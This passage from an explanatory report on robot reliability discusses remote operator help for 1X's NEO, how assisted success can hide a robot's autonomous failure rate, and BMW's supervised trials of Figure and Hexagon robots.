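The cases examined earlier give mixed evidence on whether simulation results carry over to real robots. The repairs in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* also helped on a real robot, but VLA-Corrector's gain there could have been due to chance, and SAFE was less accurate there on unfamiliar tasks. Simulation is therefore useful for finding weaknesses and discarding poor designs, but measuring the failure rate in a particular kitchen or factory requires runs there.

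### Remote help for 1X's NEO

1X is taking orders for its home robot NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and says that US deliveries will start in 2026. Market Business News reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or more complicated chores.

Remote help is a form of recovery, but it makes the success rate the customer sees higher than the rate the policy achieves alone. In this invented example, a remote operator spends ten minutes on every chore the robot can't finish alone and succeeds on 90% of them.

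| Chores the robot finishes alone | Chores finished with help available | Operator time per 100 chores |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 96% | 7.3 hours |
| 90% | 99% | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 99.9% | 10 minutes |

The customer would barely notice the difference between the first two robots, but the first needs more than four times as much human work as the second. If the first robot's operators were unavailable, its success rate would fall from 96% to 56%.

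Scheduled help can hide more of a robot's failings than rescues do. If the owner books an expert for the difficult chores, the robot never attempts them alone, so they don't count as autonomous failures. Its success rate may then rise even though the policy hasn't improved. To avoid this, a company would have to count every chore the owner requested and report what share the robot finished without human control.

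The record should also separate the time an operator spends watching from the time spent controlling the robot. If an operator watches for an hour without touching the controls, the robot has completed the chore by itself, though the hour still counts as human work. If the operator takes over for ten seconds to free a stuck gripper, the chore isn't autonomous, although the takeover may produce a valuable training example of the kind RECAP uses. A log of operator minutes and the reason for each takeover would show both the human work and the interventions. Owners also have a reason to want this log, because the operator may be looking through cameras inside their home.

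### The case for supervised deployment

Developers can reply that robots become reliable by working under supervision, and that holding them in a laboratory until they reach 99.9% would not expose failures that occur only in use. Figure reports that the forearm failed most often during months of daily use in the BMW pilot, so the company redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03, removing both a circuit board and moving cables. Data from deployed robots can also improve learned policies. When Physical Intelligence added data from laundry robots at work to its training, missed grasps and human interventions fell by about half.

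BMW applies the same reasoning. It assesses a robot on paper, then tests it on real factory jobs in a laboratory, and then gives it a short trial in a plant before starting a pilot. A wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, another robot maker, had its first short trial at BMW's Leipzig plant in December 2025, with a further test planned for April 2026 and the pilot for that summer.

This is a good argument for supervised trials, but it doesn't help outsiders tell whether a particular trial has succeeded. Supervisors can make a weak robot look dependable, or they can have less to do each month as the robot improves. The published totals for Figure 02 are consistent with either possibility. Monthly counts of cycles, failed placements and interventions would distinguish them, and Figure had already defined two of those measures before the pilot ended.

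The published accounts contain no independently measured failure or intervention rate for Figure 02 at BMW or for NEO in customers' homes. Fortune questioned BMW and corrected the impression that a fleet was at work there, and the trade press confirmed the number of robots. Robocurve released logs and video for all 300 of its trials, which shows that publishing such records is practical, although those were staged tests and not months of work.

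BMW's decision to continue with Figure is some evidence that the pilot was useful to the company. BMW Group (2026) announced in June 2026 that Figure 03 would start a different job at Spartanburg, picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them in a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them. That job is less uniform than loading three parts onto a fixture, so even a complete record from the body shop wouldn't show how often the robot would fail at the new one.
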